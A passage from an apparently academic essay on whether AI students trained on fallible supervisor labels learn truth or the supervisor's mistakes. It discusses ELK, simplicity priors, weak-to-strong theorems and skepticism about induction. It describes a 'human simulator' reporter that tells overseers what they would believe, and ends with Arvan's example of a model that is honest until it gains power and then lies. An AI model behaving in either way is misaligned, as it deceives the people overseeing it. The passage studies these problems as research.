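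Scorzato allows us to choose the shortest formulation of a theory, but only among empirically equivalent formulations, which predict the results of measurements with the same precision. Each formulation must list the quantities it treats as directly measurable, and a direct measurement must give one unbroken range. Nothing guarantees that we can measure Ξ in this way. If we could, we would be able to work out from the formula alone what was measurable and how precisely, but we do not have that information for most modern theories. The short formulation therefore omits information that should count towards its length.

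This is a reasonable way to make "green" simpler than "grue", but it helps less with fallible labels. We can read a supervisor's verdict on a million lines of code, but we have no instrument that measures whether the code is safe. If the basic vocabulary consists of what we can measure directly, it includes "the supervisor approved it", and we would have to construct "it is safe" from other measurements. Scorzato's standard therefore seems to make the true hypothesis simpler mainly in cases where we can already check whether it is true.

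### Whether the human simulator is simpler

With Christiano and colleagues' two reporters, the supervisor concept could be shorter even when the supervisor makes no mistakes in training. The human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from a video, while the direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. As the predictor grows and its concepts become less like human ones, the dictionary may grow too, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists two features that make the problem especially hard: a mismatch in concepts so severe that the translation is very complex to specify, and a human model of the world that is simpler than the predictor's.

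Either the direct translator or the human simulator could be simpler. To use invented numbers, suppose a model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits and people use 1,000 concepts to discuss the diamond. If the dictionary needs 2,000 bits per concept, the direct translator takes 2 million bits and is simpler. If it needs 50,000 bits per concept, the translator takes 50 million and the human simulator is simpler. And if the predictor already contains a model of human reasoning because people appear in its videos, the simulator needs only a pointer to that model, and the pointer might take a few hundred bits.

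As *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* explains, the worry is that reasoning to an answer much as a human would may be simpler than finding the right way to extract the answer from the predictor. People sometimes take the worry to be that the reporter will adopt the goal of looking good to humans, but none of this requires such a goal.

However, the supervisor would probably have AI assistants, which would improve as predictors did. A reporter that simulated her would have to reproduce whatever the assistants had taught her, so the simulator might also grow with the predictor.

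If the shortest reporter is the wrong one, engineers could penalize something other than length. Penalizing computation time might favor the direct translator, which can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, over the human simulator, which has to work out its own from the video. Christiano and colleagues answer that simulating a human might take a fixed amount of computation, while translation takes more as the predictor grows. They leave the question to further research, because some inferences are extremely hard and well-chosen training questions might force the simulator to do so much work that translating would be faster.

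Another of their proposals penalizes reporters that would work with many different predictors. A dictionary works with only one, but a human simulator only has to find the video and the actions, so it would work with almost any. The counterexample is a simulator that first checks whether it is attached to the predictor it was trained with, and answers nonsensically if it is not. Such a reporter needs a description of the predictor, but that description could be short even if the predictor tracked every atom in the room and so had a vast number of variables, because all the atoms obey the same few laws.

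Contestants in the Alignment Research Center's prize competition suggested recognizing the human simulator by its contents. They reasoned that because it includes a model of human reasoning, it should be easy to adapt into a program that predicts what people will do. The organizers' counterexample was a simulator scrambled too thoroughly to be adapted. Scrambling adds length and computation, but if simulating a human is much simpler than translating, the scrambled simulator is still simpler than the translator.

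### A short list that nobody can write

Collin Burns, the first author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, has argued that the truth must have a fairly short specification inside a capable model. Suppose the model has a billion internal features that each give yes-or-no answers, and one of them gives the true answer. Suppose we also have forty questions that no human can answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, is true. These questions have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible patterns of answers. If the wrong features answer more or less at random, the correct pattern will almost certainly match only the true feature. A feature that tracks human opinion would be very unlikely to match it, because people do not know the answers. The questions and 40 bits for their answers are therefore enough to specify the true feature, even though nobody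 knows what those bits are.

The obvious reply is that we cannot use a specification we cannot write down, even if it is short. Next week's winning lottery number is also short, but we cannot write it down yet. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, the forty answers are short but inaccessible from our vantage point.

A short specification can also require an enormous amount of computation. "The feature that answers these questions correctly" is a brief description, but finding the feature could take a very long search. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the program, while a neural network has to carry out the computation with the weights and layers it has, so a feature with a short program could still be hard for a network to learn. Burns's argument also assumes that the model already has a feature for the truth in a form we could read off. If the model uses unfamiliar concepts,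 reading off that feature may itself require the long dictionary.

Human opinion has a short list too. We could actually produce it by choosing forty questions that people often get wrong and writing down the answers they would give. So Burns's argument is a good response to the claim that the truth must be far more complex than human opinion, but it does not show that the truth is simpler.

### Preferences and irrationality

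A similar problem arises when an AI system tries to infer a person's preferences from her behavior. People make systematic mistakes, so the system has to work out her preferences and her irrationality together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that favoring simpler explanations will not separate the two.

They use three objects to describe a person. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation. Her reward function, R, gives a value to each action in each situation and represents what she wants. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and bias. A planner and reward function are compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy.

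Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every evening, turns it off when it rings and sleeps until eight. We would probably say that she wants to get up early but is weak-willed. Armstrong and Mindermann's first step is to describe three strange alternatives that fit any behaviour whatever. In this case they are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless of what she wants.
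- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, including setting the alarm and turning it off, and she acts on those wants perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she always chooses the worst action by her own standards.

Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair gives her policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But we can build each of the strange pairs from that program with a few extra instructions, so each is at most a small constant longer than the shortest compatible pair.

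The third step reverses her preferences. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If the true account is that she wants to get up early and is weak-willed, an almost equally short account is that she wants to stay in bed and has a planner that reverses her wants before acting on them. A system that accepted the second account would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

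These steps assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as "choose the action with the highest value" and "reverse the sign" take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result fails in some contrived languages, such as one in which the true pair has the one-character name "0".

Last, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the shortest one, because an accurate account of a person's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, and they sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this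 as a sign that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to tell which of their choices were mistakes.

The true pair might be long and still be the shortest available. Perhaps the most compact program for a person's behaviour works by representing her wants and then planning imperfectly. The strange pairs contain a program for her behaviour, so they would then be slightly longer than the true pair. The conjecture does not have enough support to rule this out. Even then, the true pair would be shorter by only a few bits, and a small change of language could reverse the order. For example, the upside-down account might be shorter in a language whose basic operation is "choose the worst" instead of "choose the best".

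Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share some assumptions of this kind that they did not learn from observation.

### From preferences to labels

Ten fallible labels are compatible with 1,024 pairs of truth and error, and it would be natural to choose the shortest pair. The same reasoning applies to this choice:

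| | A person's behaviour | A supervisor's labels |
|---|---|---|
| What we observe | her policy, π | her labels, s |
| What we want to know | her wants, R | the correct labels, y |
| What distorts it | her planner, p | her errors, e |
| A strange account with no mistakes | she wants to do whatever she does | every label is correct: y = s, e = 0 |
| A strange account with nothing but mistakes | she always does what she least wants | every label is wrong: y = NOT s, e = 1 |

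Both strange accounts of the labels take only a few more bits to describe than the labels themselves, and no account that produces the labels can be much shorter than that. Flipping both the supposed truth and the supposed errors in any account also leaves the labels unchanged. If a learner has only the labels and a preference for short accounts, that preference therefore favors the true account by at most a few bits.

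The assumption that the supervisor is right more often than not is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though very weak. It rules out the account on which she is always wrong, but not the account on which she is always right, which mistakes the supervisor concept for the truth.

The parallel is weaker in an important way, because there is usually evidence besides the supervisor's labels about which labels are correct. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows everything the person would do, and there is no other evidence about what she wants. But whales have the ear bones of mammals whatever the supervisor calls them, and anyone can put 27 marbles with 45 and count them. A student that has to account for anatomy as well as the labels can use the concept "mammal" for both. If that concept takes 500 bits, accounting for the labels takes only another 96, for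 the exception "whale or bat". A separate rule for the labels might take 400 bits on top of the 500 still needed for the anatomy. Simplicity then favours the account that contains the truth and treats the supervisor's departures from it as exceptions.

This advantage could extend to questions that people cannot judge, because the student may have evidence that people lack. But the shortest account of all the evidence still includes the supervisor's exceptions, which the student must leave out to answer correctly. An instruction to leave them out would also be short, but the labels do not provide it.

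## Guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions

Entrenchment, natural categories and simplicity would each favour the truth concept on a wide range of tasks, if they worked. An engineer may need only a conditional result, such as "if a good rule is among these thousand, this method will probably find one almost as good". Mathematicians can prove such results, including some about students trained on fallible labels. Before she relies on one, she has to find the assumption that excludes the supervisor concept and ask whether it holds for her task.

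### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept that no method of learning from data alone does well in every possible situation. But they point out that many standard methods also need the user to supply a model, which here means a set of candidate rules. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it is given.

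Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Suppose there are N candidates and n examples, and that the training examples and all later ones are independent draws from the same source. Then, on average:

error of the chosen rule − error of the best candidate ≤ √(ln N ÷ 2n)

With 1,024 candidates and 1,000 examples, the chosen rule's expected error is at most about 5.9 percentage points above the best candidate's. With 10,000 examples, the limit falls to about 1.9 points. These limits hold whatever the source of the examples. The same mathematics shows that picking the candidate with the most mistakes leads to an error close to the worst candidate's as examples accumulate. This is a reason to prefer picking the candidate with the fewest mistakes, though the theorem does not show that the set contains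 a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction for simplicity, arguing that learning theory can justify a method relative to a model but cannot show that any model is right for every situation.

If the supervisor labels the examples, "error" in the formula means disagreement with her labels. As with Solomonoff induction, the guarantee then covers only the prediction of those labels. If the supervisor concept is among the candidates, it is the best one because its error is zero. The guarantee can favor the truth concept only if the user has left the supervisor concept out of the candidates.

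Nobody writes down a list of candidate hypotheses for a neural network. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the separation between method and model is much more contentious in deep learning, where it is also harder to say which assumption needs defending.

### Norton's local facts

Hume thought that every induction rests on one principle, that nature is uniform. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that everyone has the same mother.

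John Norton, a philosopher of science, builds his material theory of induction on this idea. In his view, an induction is good because of a fact about its subject matter, and no general rule can replace that fact. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all bismuth does, but we can't infer that all wax melts at 91 °C because a few samples do. The two inferences have the same form, but bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. For emeralds, the relevant fact might be that traces of chromium or vanadium make them green, and that these traces absorb the same light whenever anyone looks.

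On Norton's view, what we can infer from labels depends on facts about the particular supervisor. If she checked every sum with a calculator, that supports the conclusion that her next label will be correct. If she never learned to carry, we can use that fact to help predict her next label, but not to conclude that it will be correct.

But we know these facts by induction too. We believe that elements have uniform melting points because chemists have tested many samples, and that inference depends on a further fact. Norton holds that giving up universal rules blocks Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that it does, because each fact we rely on must still be justified by another, and they concede that their own account has the same problem. Samir Okasha, another philosopher who favours local assumptions, finds this regress less troubling than Hume's circle, since no step depends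 on an untestable claim about the whole world. That seems right for sums, where the regress soon reaches something an engineer would accept, such as the reliability of calculators. But if nobody can tell whether a supervisor's verdicts on a million lines of code are correct, we lack even the first fact needed to justify learning from them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept general methods of induction as long as the local assumptions are an explicit input, whereas Norton opposes every formal scheme, including Bayes' rule.

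### Counting changes of mind

Another way to get a conditional justification is to choose an aim and work out which methods achieve it. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) starts with the aim of eventually settling on the truth. This rules out very little, because someone who projects "grue" for a century and then switches to "green" also achieves it. Schulte therefore adds further aims, notably reaching the truth quickly and steadily. The aim that matters for grue is steadiness, which we can measure by how often a method might have to change its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* treats this approach as part of a wider field that studies which questions a learner can reliably answer.

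Suppose a gemologist examines one emerald a day, and the only possibilities are that all of them are green or that they are green up to some day and blue from then on. One strategy is to say "all green" until a blue emerald turns up. If that happens on day 20, she concludes that emeralds are blue from day 20 onwards and never has to change her mind again, so she changes it at most once.

A second learner starts by predicting that the emeralds will be blue from day 10. If the tenth emerald is green, she has to give up this prediction. She could move the date to day 11, then day 12, and so on, but if all emeralds are green, she would keep moving it forever. To settle on the truth in that case, she must eventually switch to "all green", and a blue emerald on some later day would then force another change. Her worst case is at least two changes, so the first learner's method is better by this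 standard.

Renaming the colours does not change the count, which depends only on which sequences of observations are possible. This is an advantage over proposals whose conclusions "grue" speakers can reverse by redefining a few words.

Chart objected that the result depends on the list of possibilities. Reversing the example shows this. Suppose t is day 10, and emeralds are either all grue, or grue until some day and bleen from then on. "All emeralds are green" is still possible, because green emeralds are grue before day 10 and bleen afterwards. But now a learner who starts with "all grue" changes her mind at most once. A learner who starts with "all green" might change hers twice, if she sees a blue emerald on day 10, switches to "all grue", and then sees a green one on day 15.

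Schulte accepted the example and took it as evidence that the method has no built-in bias towards green. In his view, the question of which hypothesis the evidence supports is incomplete until someone specifies the alternatives. This position is consistent, but it gives up on favouring "green" on the evidence alone. The choice between the two lists needs its own defence, and people who find the first list more natural are probably relying on the preference that the argument was supposed to justify.

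### Following the methods that have predicted best

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, proposes a strategy that needs no list of possible worlds. The strategy, which he calls meta-induction, is to average the predictions of other methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. He argues that it will do about as well as the best available method, whichever that turns out to be, but he doesn't try to show that induction will succeed.

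This rests on theorems about combining expert advice. In a standard version, every prediction gets a penalty between 0 and 1, and averaging several predictions never gives a worse penalty than the average of their penalties. If there are m methods and n rounds, and the weights are set suitably, then:

average penalty of the strategy − average penalty of the best method ≤ √(ln m ÷ 2n)

With ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the difference is at most about 0.034. The ten could include a fortune teller and a method that projects "grue". If the fortune teller kept predicting correctly, the strategy would follow her. Schurz then argues that ordinary scientific induction has the best record so far, so someone who follows the best record should use it. He denies that this is circular, because the theorem supports the strategy without assuming that induction works.

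The theorem assumes nothing about how the world behaves, but it does assume that the outcome of each round becomes known. Before t, the methods that project "green" and "grue" have the same record, so their relative weights stay at their initial values. The strategy can abandon "grue" soon after t, when the "grue" method's predictions start to fail.

Schulte's argument also depends on later observations. His second learner has to change her mind only because somebody examines the tenth emerald. If the examinations stop before then, neither learner ever changes her mind, and the difference between them disappears.

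For a student, the corresponding observation would be the correct answer to a separating case. Sometimes that answer comes late, as when a program that passed review crashes a month after release, and it can then serve as evidence in both arguments. But outside the competence region, the supervisor doesn't give the correct answer, and there may be no one else who can.

If the supervisor's labels count as the outcomes, both arguments support learning the supervisor concept. A student that starts with this concept never has to revise its hypothesis, and Schurz's strategy would shift weight towards whichever method predicts the supervisor's mistakes.

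### The misfit bound

The weak-to-strong theorems are different, because they give conditions under which a student can improve on its supervisor without ever seeing a correct label. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks in which the answer is a number, such as a score for a film review. They measured error by squaring the distance between two answers and averaging over all inputs. Their main result is:

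student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

The misfit is the disagreement between the student and the supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. All three are average squared distances, so an error of 0.30 doesn't mean that 30% of the answers are wrong.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the student must be able to learn the correct rule. Second, any weighted average of two learnable rules must also be learnable, which is true, for example, if training adjusts only the network's last linear layer. Third, training must find the learnable rule closest to the supervisor's over the whole range of inputs. The theorem does not restrict the supervisor's mistakes.

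To illustrate the theorem, suppose two reviews both deserve a score of 0.6, and the student represents them in the same way, so it has to give them the same score. The supervisor gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The student's closest fit to those scores is 0.5 for both. The supervisor's error is (0.16 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.10, the misfit is 0.09, and the student's error is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. The student is more accurate than the supervisor because it cannot reproduce the supervisor's two different scores.

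Suppose instead that the supervisor was right and the reviews deserved 0.2 and 0.8. The misfit is still 0.09, but the student's scores are now less accurate than the supervisor's. The theorem does not apply, because the correct rule gives the two reviews different scores and the student can't learn it. An engineer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but whether it is a gain or a loss depends on the first condition. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for a student that can only come close to the correct rule and sees a limited number of labels. This version has the same form, but adds error terms that shrink as the student's best possible rule gets closer to the correct one and the number of labels grows.

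The limit on what the student can learn excludes the supervisor concept here. If the student can learn the supervisor's rule, then the closest rule available to it is that rule itself, the misfit is zero, and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. A more capable student may represent the truth better, which helps with the first condition, but it may also be able to copy mistakes that a cruder student could not.

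*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, but only for an unusual way of training. It measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and gives different results depending on their order. The guarantee requires the student's predictions to come first, whereas ordinary training puts the labels first. It also requires the student to average the outputs of many simple classifiers, because the outputs of single ones don't satisfy the second condition.

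Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in classification, the student's improvement over its supervisor is at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Successfully training the student on the supervisor's labels reduces this disagreement, which lowers the limit on how much the student can improve.

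### Mistakes that are costly to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) allows for a student that could copy some of the supervisor's mistakes only by getting other labels wrong. In the paper's example, the supervisor is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

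The rule would mislabel "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive and correctly label "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. Suppose the student gives paraphrases the same label. If it copies the first label, it will also label the second review positive, which contradicts the supervisor's label. When correctly labelled paraphrases outnumber mislabelled ones, the student fits the labels better by classifying them all as negative.

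Lang and colleagues define neighbours as inputs that count as similar, such as paraphrases. Expansion means, roughly, that large groups of correctly labelled inputs have many neighbours among the mislabelled ones. A number c measures its strength. If c = 0.8 and a student answers correctly on 90% of the correctly labelled negative reviews, then more than 72% of the mislabelled negative reviews are neighbours of the ones it got right. A student that always gives neighbours the same answer will also be right about those mislabelled reviews.

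For such a student, if a is the supervisor's error rate on inputs with a given correct label, and the expansion is strong enough for the theorem to apply:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + a × (1 − 1.5c)

With a = 10%, a disagreement of 8% and c = 0.8, the limit on the student's error is 0.08 + 0.10 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.06, so the student must be more accurate than its supervisor. Without expansion, the limit would be 18%, the sum of the disagreement and a. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result under the more realistic assumption that the student gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours.

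Two assumptions together rule out the supervisor concept. The first is that the supervisor's mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours (expansion), and the second is that the student treats neighbours alike. A student that only counts words violates the second assumption. It can match every one of the supervisor's labels by giving "incredible" a large positive weight and "horrible" a large negative one, and learn nothing more. Lang and colleagues found a gain for a student that used a pretrained model's representation of each review, but only on negative reviews, where they also measured much stronger expansion.

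Whether a student can copy the mistakes of the supervisor who never carries depends on which statements count as neighbours. She rejects "27 + 45 = 72" and accepts "22 + 50 = 72". If statements are neighbours when their two sides have the same values, a student that treats neighbours alike can't copy her mistake. If they are neighbours only when the additions need the same carries, the neighbours of "27 + 45 = 72" include "26 + 46 = 72", which she also rejects, and a student can copy all such mistakes while still treating neighbours alike. The theorem allows any definition of neighbours, but it is useful only if the student behaves as one of the helpful definitions requires. This brings back Quine's question about which things are really similar.

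The same difficulty arises with whales. A student that represents whales as a tight group, well separated from land mammals, can label every whale a non-mammal without mislabeling any dogs. A better representation might therefore make the supervisor's exception easier to learn.

Expansion could also help with inputs that the supervisor leaves unlabelled, if they have enough labelled neighbours. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to overlap points, which are inputs that contain both a pattern the supervisor can use and one that only the student can use. A dog has visible fur and the ear bones of a mammal. If the supervisor recognizes mammals by their fur, her labels for dogs could teach a student to use the ear bones, and the student could then recognize a whale that she had left unlabelled. The theorem doesn't help if none of the inputs the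 supervisor can label resembles the ones she can't.

### When refined labels are still wrong

Label refinement also uses what the student already knows, by having it correct the labels before it trains on them. The engineers show the student some questions with the supervisor's answers, ask it to answer new questions using these examples, and train it on its own answers. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under their assumptions, label refinement leaves an error that no amount of data can remove.

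Some guarantees assume that a pretrained model is a mixture of several ways of answering. Suppose a model answers sometimes as an expert would and sometimes as an amateur would, and engineers train it on a supervisor's examples to get only the expert's answers. Some of her examples are mistaken, so they partly fit the amateur, and training on them doesn't rule out the amateur's way of answering. If the trained model gives the expert a weight of 80% and the amateur 20%, and the expert is right 95% of the time and the amateur 60%, the model's refined labels will be right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of the time. Refining the labels for a million more questions won't raise that accuracy.

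Training directly on the supervisor's labels also fails to reach the correct rule in this setting, even if the engineers mix in data from the original model. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which rest on different assumptions and under which a student can improve on its supervisor and still fall short of the truth. Somerstep and colleagues also show that another procedure would reach the correct rule as the data grew, so the necessary information is available. However, this procedure is idealized, and they say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

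### A model of the supervisor's beliefs

If engineers knew why the supervisor had given each label, they could allow for her mistakes. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed this approach for human feedback in a 2025 paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They argue that a person's ratings reflect both what she wants and what she believes the AI system has done, so a model of her beliefs should help to recover what she wants.

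Return to the owner of the diamond, and suppose she rates two videos. The first convinces her that there is a 90% chance the diamond is safe, and she gives it 9 points. The second leaves her only 20% confident, and she gives it 2. If v is the value she puts on a safe diamond and w the value she puts on a stolen one, and each rating is an average weighted by her beliefs, then:

0.9v + 0.1w = 9 and 0.2v + 0.8w = 2

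The solution is v = 10 and w = 0, so she wants the diamond to be safe. Now suppose a thief had tampered with the camera in the first video and the diamond was already gone. An AI system that ignored her beliefs would conclude that she gives a theft 9 points. A system with a correct model of her beliefs can learn what she wants even from a rating that was based on a mistake.

Here the model of her beliefs excludes the supervisor concept, "whatever she would rate highly". As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the engineers can't confirm that model from her behaviour alone, because a different account of her beliefs would fit the same two ratings with different values for v and w. Even a correct model may not be enough to determine v and w. If both videos had left her 90% confident, the engineers would have one equation for two unknowns. Lang and Forré analyse when this ambiguity remains.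 They also suggest a weaker requirement, that the model be able to represent her actual beliefs, among other possibilities.

Someone can know what the supervisor wants without knowing whether the diamond is safe. The AI system needs to find that out for itself and use what it finds. The method is therefore more helpful when the supervisor has the right aims but is mistaken about the facts than when the engineers want to learn the facts.

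### Independent supervisors

Another assumption is that several supervisors make errors independently. Suppose three supervisors each label 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so a majority vote is right on 97.2%. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right on only 90%.

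Partly shared mistakes also remove much of the benefit of voting. Suppose all three supervisors are wrong together on 5% of questions and make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is right 90% of the time overall. The majority vote is then right about 94.2% of the time. Adding more supervisors of the same kind could never raise this above 95%, because they would all be wrong on the same 5%.

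If supervisors make mistakes independently, a single rule for "what the supervisors would say" is unlikely to match all their mistakes. The independence has to hold among questions with the same correct answer, and this condition is easily violated. Three people who each get one sum in ten wrong at random may satisfy it, but three who went to the same school and never learned to carry do not. Three supervisors who find the same questions hard also violate it, even if they have never met.

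How often the supervisors agree gives some evidence about whether their mistakes are independent. With independent mistakes and 90% accuracy, all three should give the same label on 72.9% + 0.1% = 73% of questions. If they agree far more often than that, either they share mistakes or they are more than 90% accurate. Finding out which requires the correct answers to at least some of the questions on which they agree.

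## The sceptical case that no preference can be justified

Theorems about weak supervision favour the truth only under certain assumptions, and an engineer who relies on the theorems has to defend those assumptions. A sceptic holds that the engineer cannot, because any defence depends on another preference that also needs defending. The sceptic's most secure argument rests on a count that nobody disputes. Other sceptical arguments have stronger conclusions but need more premises.

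### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a box holds four stones, each of them red, green or blue. We have looked at two, and both are green. Each of the other two could be any of the three colours, so nine ways of colouring the stones fit what we have seen. The third stone is red in three of them, green in three and blue in three.

Ebtekar and colleagues state the general result for n possible inputs, k possible answers and m inputs whose answers we have observed. The proof takes two lines:

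- A rule that fits the observations can give any of k answers at each of the n − m other inputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit.
- If we also fix the answer at one of those inputs, n − m − 1 inputs remain free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the rules give that answer, whichever answer we fixed.

A learner that uses only its observations makes the same prediction about the third stone whichever of the nine colourings is correct, so it is right in three and wrong in six. No other way of using the observations does better over all nine.

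Setting aside some of the data as a test does not help. Suppose we pick one of the nine colourings at random, check it against the third stone, and repeat until one passes. If the third stone is green, three colourings can pass, and they predict red, green and blue for the fourth stone. The colouring we end up with has passed a test it could have failed, but its prediction about the fourth stone is still no better than a guess.

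### Why past problems do not settle the next one

An engineer might respond that simple rules predicted better than contrived ones on a thousand earlier tasks, so she expects the same on the next task. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the same count applies to choosing a bias from experience, because that is also a learning problem, in which each past problem is a single input and the complete rule that solved it is the answer.

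Suppose each problem consists of three yes-or-no questions, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules. A learner has seen the full solutions to 100 problems, and the simplest of the eight rules was correct every time. Among the possible sequences of 101 solutions that begin with those 100, each of the eight rules comes last equally often. To expect the simplest rule to be correct again, the learner must prefer some of these sequences to others, and the first 100 problems did not provide that preference.

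In this version, the learner is allowed to know the complete solution to every past problem. But every sequence of problems counts as possible, including those in which the last problem is unrelated to the others. The sceptic must also give all these sequences equal weight to conclude that experience teaches nothing about the next problem. Equal weights would describe the problems poorly if they had a common source, such as one textbook. The sceptic will ask how we know that they have a common source, and we know such things from experience. Kemp and colleagues' models of overhypotheses stop this regress by building in a preference at the top level.

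Natural selection can strengthen a bias already in a population but cannot create one, so evolution does not provide a preference without assuming one, as Quine hoped it would. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born to compute some function on the numbers from 0 to 18. Every day the creatures receive a number, and only those that return the same number survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive these three tests will pass the fourth. Natural selection works here exactly as Bayes' rule does.

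### Evidence needs a list of special properties

*Not Enough There There* (Titelbaum, 2010) uses a generalization of Goodman's riddle to cast doubt on one reply to the sceptic. Most people would say that a thousand green emeralds are evidence, for any observer, that the next one will be green. If they are right, we should not give equal weight to all the rules that fit the observations.

He argues against the idea that evidence can favour one hypothesis over another objectively, depending only on the evidence and the two hypotheses and not on who is judging. The idea must also cover cases where logic alone doesn't settle which hypothesis is true. For instance, if someone draws a number from 1 to 10 at random, the evidence that it is no higher than 5 favours "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7", although it proves neither.

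Suppose that swapping two predicates throughout our description turns each of two hypotheses into the other but leaves the evidence equivalent. The form of the sentences then gives no reason to favour either hypothesis. "Green" and "grue" are such a pair. Swapping them turns "every emerald examined before t is green" into "every emerald examined before t is grue", which is true in exactly the same circumstances. But it also turns "the next emerald after t is green" into "the next emerald after t is grue", and vice versa.

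Titelbaum proves that such an exchange is available for any evidence and any two hypotheses with no special logical connections between them. We can always construct a language that expresses all three adequately and in which exchanging predicates swaps the hypotheses but leaves the evidence equivalent. So if evidence ever favours one of the two hypotheses, the favouring relation must treat some properties as special before any evidence arrives. Evidence by itself can rule out some possible worlds but cannot rank the rest.

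Even if Lewis's natural properties are the ones induction should favour, we would have to find out which properties are natural, and no observation entails the answer. To judge which list of natural properties our evidence favours, we would already need the list. Entrenchment does not remove this circularity. In the late eighteenth century, chemists had used "phlogiston" for longer than "oxygen", but they could still reasonably wonder which belonged in the laws of nature.

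Titelbaum also considers whether people could reach the right list by adjusting their list and their judgements about evidence to each other, much as Goodman recommended for rules and inferences. Suppose two people with the same evidence follow this procedure, one starting with "green" on her list and the other with "grue". If they end with different views, what the evidence favours depends on which list a person starts with. If they end with the same view, the procedure must have treated green and grue differently.

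A defender of objective favouring could claim that we know without evidence which properties are special. Titelbaum finds this hard to believe. For much of history "odourless" probably seemed a natural category, but the chemicals that people can smell have almost nothing else in common. Aristotle's followers thought it natural for objects to move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it. Newton and others had to discover that location makes no such difference.

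Alternatively, one could say that evidence favours hypotheses objectively but that people can never tell when it does. Titelbaum thinks this has strange consequences. In his example, a chemist called Roxy has evidence that is evenly balanced between the phlogiston and oxygen theories. Because oxygen is a natural kind, on this view she would be justified in expecting the result that the oxygen theory predicts in any experiment she imagines. After imagining enough experiments, she could conclude that the oxygen theory is true without carrying any out.

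Titelbaum therefore prefers to give up objective favouring, except where logic settles the matter. On this view, evidence otherwise favours a hypothesis only relative to something a person brings to it, such as her language or her initial probabilities. He thinks biologists can still rationally classify organisms as they do, provided they don't suppose that the evidence alone compels them to. But two people with the same evidence may then reasonably disagree, and no set of labels, however large, favours the truth concept for every learner.

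### Arvan on testing language models

The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies underdetermination to AI safety. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article for Scientific American, summarizes a proof from his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its goals.

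Both rules fit everything anyone could observe before that date. The date has now passed, but choosing a later date gives a new rule that fits all the data so far, as with "grue". Arvan argues that a model can face so many situations that the number of such rules is effectively infinite, while researchers can test only a tiny fraction of the situations. In particular, no one has tested a model that actually controlled critical infrastructure, only models in simulations.

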